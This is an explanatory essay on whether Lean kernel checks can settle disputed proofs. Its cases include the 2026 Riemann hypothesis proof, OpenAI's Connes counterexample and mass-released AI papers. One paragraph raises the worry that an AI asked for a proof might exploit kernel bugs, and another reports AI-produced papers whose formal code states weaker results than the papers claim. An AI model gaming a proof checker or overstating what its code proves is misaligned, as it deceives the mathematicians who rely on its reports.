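The two sides of the abc dispute have always accepted the same rules but disagree about whether one step follows from another. Disputes of that sort usually end quickly. Heawood could end the one over Kempe's argument with a single map on which Kempe's method visibly failed. Nobody has anything comparable for Corollary 3.12. Scholze and Stix do not say that the abc conjecture is false, so they have no counterexample, and their diagram has not persuaded people who doubt that it represents the argument. To make their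 case, defenders have to get a reader through hundreds of pages, and most specialists are no longer willing to try.

Topaz thinks that when a theory is this large and this contested, careful people reading in good faith can reach very different conclusions, and the ordinary ways of checking proofs can fail. His team has tried to make the dispute more like the one over Brouwer's assumption, where both sides know what is in question. Its members believe that if somebody proves the agreement they have isolated, then Corollary 3.12 and the abc conjecture will follow. Someone can accept that conditional without accepting Mochizuki's proof. Mochizuki's group has sent Topaz's team Lean code meant to supply the missing part, but much of the code still consists of components whose contents nobody has yet formalized.

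## Whether a computer check can settle what experts dispute

Referees can fail to settle whether a proof is correct even when nobody disputes it. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. His proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer calculation. A panel of referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui 2026), a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, reports that the referees were "99% certain" but could not check all the calculations.

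The main paper appeared in 2005 with the referees' caveat. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the whole proof so that a computer could check every step. His team finished in August 2014 and published its account in 2017. More referees would not have helped much, because no person could redo the calculations by hand.

### How a proof checker works

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". Anyone can check such a list by comparing symbols, without understanding the subject. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article written strictly this way. Published proofs skip steps that trained readers can supply, and the skipped steps may contain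 gaps.

In Lean's format for formal proofs, a statement is a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that kind. The author, who may be a person or an AI model, usually writes commands such as "use induction on n", which Lean turns into one long proof object. A small program called the kernel then uses fixed rules to work out what the object proves and compares this with the statement. If the author made a mistake or a command has a fault, the kernel rejects the proof object. So a reader has to trust the kernel but not the author.

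Every proof starts from axioms, and Lean can list the ones a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets us choose a member of any nonempty collection, and the third lets us count related objects as equal, as people do with 1/2 and 2/4. Together they imply that every statement is either true or false, which Brouwer refused to assume. Lean also lets an author skip a proof by typing "sorry", and the list shows this too.

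When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the listed axioms. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, names three broad ways a release can still fail. The formal statement may not be the intended one. Something may have bypassed the kernel, for example by adding an axiom. The kernel or the software around it may have a defect.

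A computer check also covers only the formal proof. A paper published alongside it may still contain a gap, so a referee who finds one can be right about the paper even though the theorem has been proved.

### Whether the statement is the right one

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to bring Lean to mathematicians, discusses the first kind of failure in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement because it is grammatical, but would reject any proof of it.

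This slip would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally limited the theorem to positive whole numbers smaller than 1, Lean would accept a very short proof, because there are no such numbers and so no counterexamples. In a claimed refutation of a conjecture, the danger is a definition so loose that it lets in a "counterexample" the conjecture never covered.

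The amount a reader has to check varies widely. For the Riemann hypothesis it is only a few lines, because the definitions are already in Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics that human experts review. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit a proof.

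The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is much harder to state. The company Axiom released a formal proof of it, and the statement proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since most mistakes in defining a complicated group would make the classification false and so impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

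### Checking 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 175,187 Lean files containing 17,374,215 lines. The accompanying four-page note does not contain the proof. He explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the people who maintain and use the software, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. It reports four checks, which follow questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

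- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the files without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a file containing only Mathlib's statement and confirmed that they match.
- Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

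The other checkers were there because Lean's kernel had turned out to have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few serious bugs for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some users worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner has seen no AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. He supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that the checker can never accept a proof of a false statement.

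That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it, so the new checker's guarantee partly depends on the old checker. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a second version written in the programming language Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. For a false theorem to get through, several programs would have to fail on the same proof.

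Outsiders have since repeated the check. Schiller rebuilt the files in 52 hours on a 20-core machine and found that the theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) reports a reproduction on a different type of processor. On November 25, a rewritten proof of the same theorems appeared. It has 112,827 lines, about 1/150 the length of the original, and independent checks with six kernels finished the next day.

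### How an unfounded debunking spread

Singal describes how a critic announced a potentially fatal flaw on the day of the release, when experts had barely begun to look at the proof. Two days after the joint statement, the critic posted a preprint claiming that the code does not prove the hypothesis. The accounts that shared one of the critic's posts included four with about 170,000 to 264,000 followers each. A well-known academic sceptic of AI also helped spread the claim, and a mention by the prediction market Polymarket may have moved the odds a little. Singal thinks the claim appealed to people already convinced that AI companies exaggerate.

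The critic noticed that one condition in the proof, apparently meant to express a fact about geometry, is defined in the code as "True", so everything satisfies it. From this the critic concluded that the whole proof is an empty tautology, a claim that can be tested without any number theory.

Schiller confirmed that the trivial condition is among the nearly 1.5 million definitions, theorems and other items that the final theorem depends on. But a trivial step cannot make a checked proof invalid. A proof that 7 is prime may include the line "2 = 2", and the other lines still have to show that 7 is prime. If a later step had needed a real fact about geometry and had only the trivial condition to use, the kernel would have rejected that step. Schiller traced the condition through the proof and found that it is passed along, but found no sign that any later step extracts information from it.

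The critic accepted that the final theorem has the form of Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, so the objection does not concern the statement. The critic also did not identify a defect in the kernel or a way around it. A bystander who hears that someone has debunked a checked proof can ask whether the critic has found any of these three faults. If not, the critic's credentials add no further evidence once the objection has been answered.

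### Connes's rigidity conjecture

An objection to a counterexample OpenAI announced in August 2026 was more serious, because it concerned whether the formal objects were the intended ones.

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. From any group one can build a von Neumann algebra, a system of operators on an often infinite-dimensional space. Two different groups can produce the same algebra. Around 1980 the mathematician Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if a group meets two conditions. Every element except the identity must have infinitely many conjugates (ICC), which are versions of it that other elements of the group produce. The group must also have property (T), a strong form of rigidity that David Kazhdan introduced.

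OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published on August 1, included a counterexample to a conjecture, with about 37,000 lines of Lean. A day later, J. L. Nielsen responded with a paper calling it invalid. In the abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mathstodon, Nielsen claims "two independent paths to failure" and says that the conjecture remains open. According to the Chinese news report *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), Nielsen argued that one of OpenAI's groups is not ICC and does not have property (T). If that is right, either the code defines property (T) wrongly, or it proves the property for only part of the group, or the group in the code is not the one OpenAI describes.

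Nielsen also formalized the objections in Lean, where they compiled without errors, so both sides could say that Lean had accepted their work. Unless the kernel has a bug, Lean cannot accept proofs of contradictory statements about the same group under the same definitions, so the two sets of files must concern different objects or use different definitions. Someone has to read the files to find out which ones match Connes's conjecture.

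Specialists concluded that the conjecture is false. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a second counterexample, which Zhou found with help from an OpenAI model but independently of the company's work. Zhou had a draft by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement, and three professors commented on the paper. Zhou's groups would refute the conjecture even if OpenAI's did not.

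Zhou also treats OpenAI's result as a disproof and explains why it works. Each of OpenAI's two basic groups combines the same group H with a commutative group on which H acts. In the first commutative group, applying any element twice gives the identity. The second has elements that must be applied four times, and no element of H except the identity gives the identity after finitely many repetitions, so the two combined groups differ. However, the algebra depends only on how H moves the points of a certain space built from the commutative group. H moves them the same way in both cases, so the two groups have the same algebra.

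Despite Nielsen's objection, Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, also records the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI. Specialists had less reason to resist this result than some others because, as Zhou notes, they had already come to think the original conjecture was too broad.

### The October papers

The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October tested mathematicians' patience and judgement. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes a topologist who complained that mathematicians now had to either check everything or concede that all the conjectures were proved.

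The three papers that OpenAI withdrew were in algebraic geometry and shared a mistaken minus sign, and none had a Lean proof. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 other proofs that needed repairs within days, and consider such repairs normal for new mathematics. Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton University, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in his field too vague to check, so he could not name a flaw in them. Their theorems may still be true, but readers had no proof to rely on.

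OpenAI initially claimed formal proofs for about 42% of the papers. In November, Buzzard put the share that came with any Lean code at around 45%, but some of that code covers less than the paper does. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, had heard that some formal statements were weaker than the papers' claims, and a handful had technical faults that were easy to fix.

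The question arose again in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one counterexample to a famous conjecture about four-dimensional spheres, while the accompanying manuscripts claim infinitely many. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but the claim of infinitely many depends on the manuscripts.

Specialists don't have time to check so many papers, and one journal reviewer found a way to shift the work to the author. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer rejected it without looking for a mistake, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one that is hard to find, and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean with the help of AI. When Fukui did so, he found the gap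 himself, because the last step forced him to write out a claim that his manuscript had passed over without proof.

### How much doubt a check leaves

Suppose Lean has accepted a proof of a conjecture. A bystander gives a 2% chance that the formal statement mistranslates it and a 0.01% chance that an error got past all the checkers. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about the translation. Running ten more checkers would lower the 0.01% but not the 2%. If a careful reader who would notice half of all mistranslations finds nothing wrong, the 2% falls to about 1%.

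Then a critic says that a definition in the statement is wrong. Suppose this objection has a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds of a mistranslation rise from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9%. That is a good reason to have someone read the definition, but the statement is still probably right. An objection with a ratio of 16, like the specialist's rejection in the earlier examples, would raise the probability to 25%.

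If the critic instead complains that a step in the middle of the proof is trivial, the figure should stay at about 2%, because a correct proof can contain trivial steps too. A specialist who says that a step of the formal proof does not follow is claiming that the kernel made a mistake. Even with a likelihood ratio of 16, her objection would raise the probability of such a mistake only from 0.01% to about 0.16%.

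The 2% is an assumption that should vary by case. For the Riemann hypothesis it should be much lower, since experts had vetted a short statement before the proof existed. For an October paper whose Lean code nobody has read, it should be higher, because about one in eight results with code turned out to lack a formal version of the main theorem.

### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes claims that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He follows Descartes, who held that one should accept nothing until entirely convinced of it. Mathematicians can meet this standard better than most people because they can test an idea by trying to imagine it false. Anyone who tries to picture a straight line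 crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't. A Lean certificate does not give a reader this experience, and Friedman says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Fukui, by contrast, argues that nobody had to accept the Riemann proof on an editor's word, because anyone with a computer can compile the files, list the axioms, compare the statement and run the kernel again. The logs are also public, whereas a referee's report is usually confidential and the referee's check cannot be rerun.

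It is a little generous to say that "anyone with a computer" can check such a proof. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores. A check is less independent when the proof's author provides the hardware. This is less of a problem for the shorter version of the Riemann proof.

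Friedman is right about most people who believe the result, since they know of the check only from reports. But they have to take much less on trust than they would with an ordinary expert verdict. Someone who reports that the kernel accepted a file needs to be honest and able to run the program, but does not need good judgement about number theory. Dozens of people reported the same result, and any one of them could have embarrassed the others by showing that the files do not compile. Their agreement is also stronger evidence than agreement among specialists with the same training, who may all misjudge the same step.

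People who run the check themselves rely on even less testimony, though they trust the machine and the experts who vetted the definitions. Friedman's standard would also count most ordinary mathematics as an appeal to authority. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about 100 authors, and no referee read all of it. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. He thought such errors survive because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail, and he spent his last years on foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

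### Whether a proof must be intelligible

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians value proofs for giving reasons to believe a theorem that do not depend on testimony. In practice mathematicians often trust one another's results, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. For this, they say, people must be able to understand and share the proof. On this view, 17 million lines that nobody has understood are not the kind of proof that mathematicians want.

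Their demand is more plausible than O'Neil's, since Heegner's proof was intelligible even while it convinced hardly anyone. But making intelligibility part of the definition has the awkward result that the Riemann argument would become a proof once mathematicians understood all of it, without any of its steps changing. The shorter version has already led to a 265-page guide for human readers, although the guide assumes thirteen claims without proving them. It seems simpler to say that Alpöge and Claude have proved the hypothesis and that people do not yet understand the proof well.

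Understanding is valuable whichever definition one prefers. Mathematicians use the ideas in a proof to solve other problems, and a certificate alone gives them few such ideas. Even the joint statement on the Riemann proof refers to future work that will explain the new ideas. But De Toffoli and Duede's objection is no reason to doubt the hypothesis.
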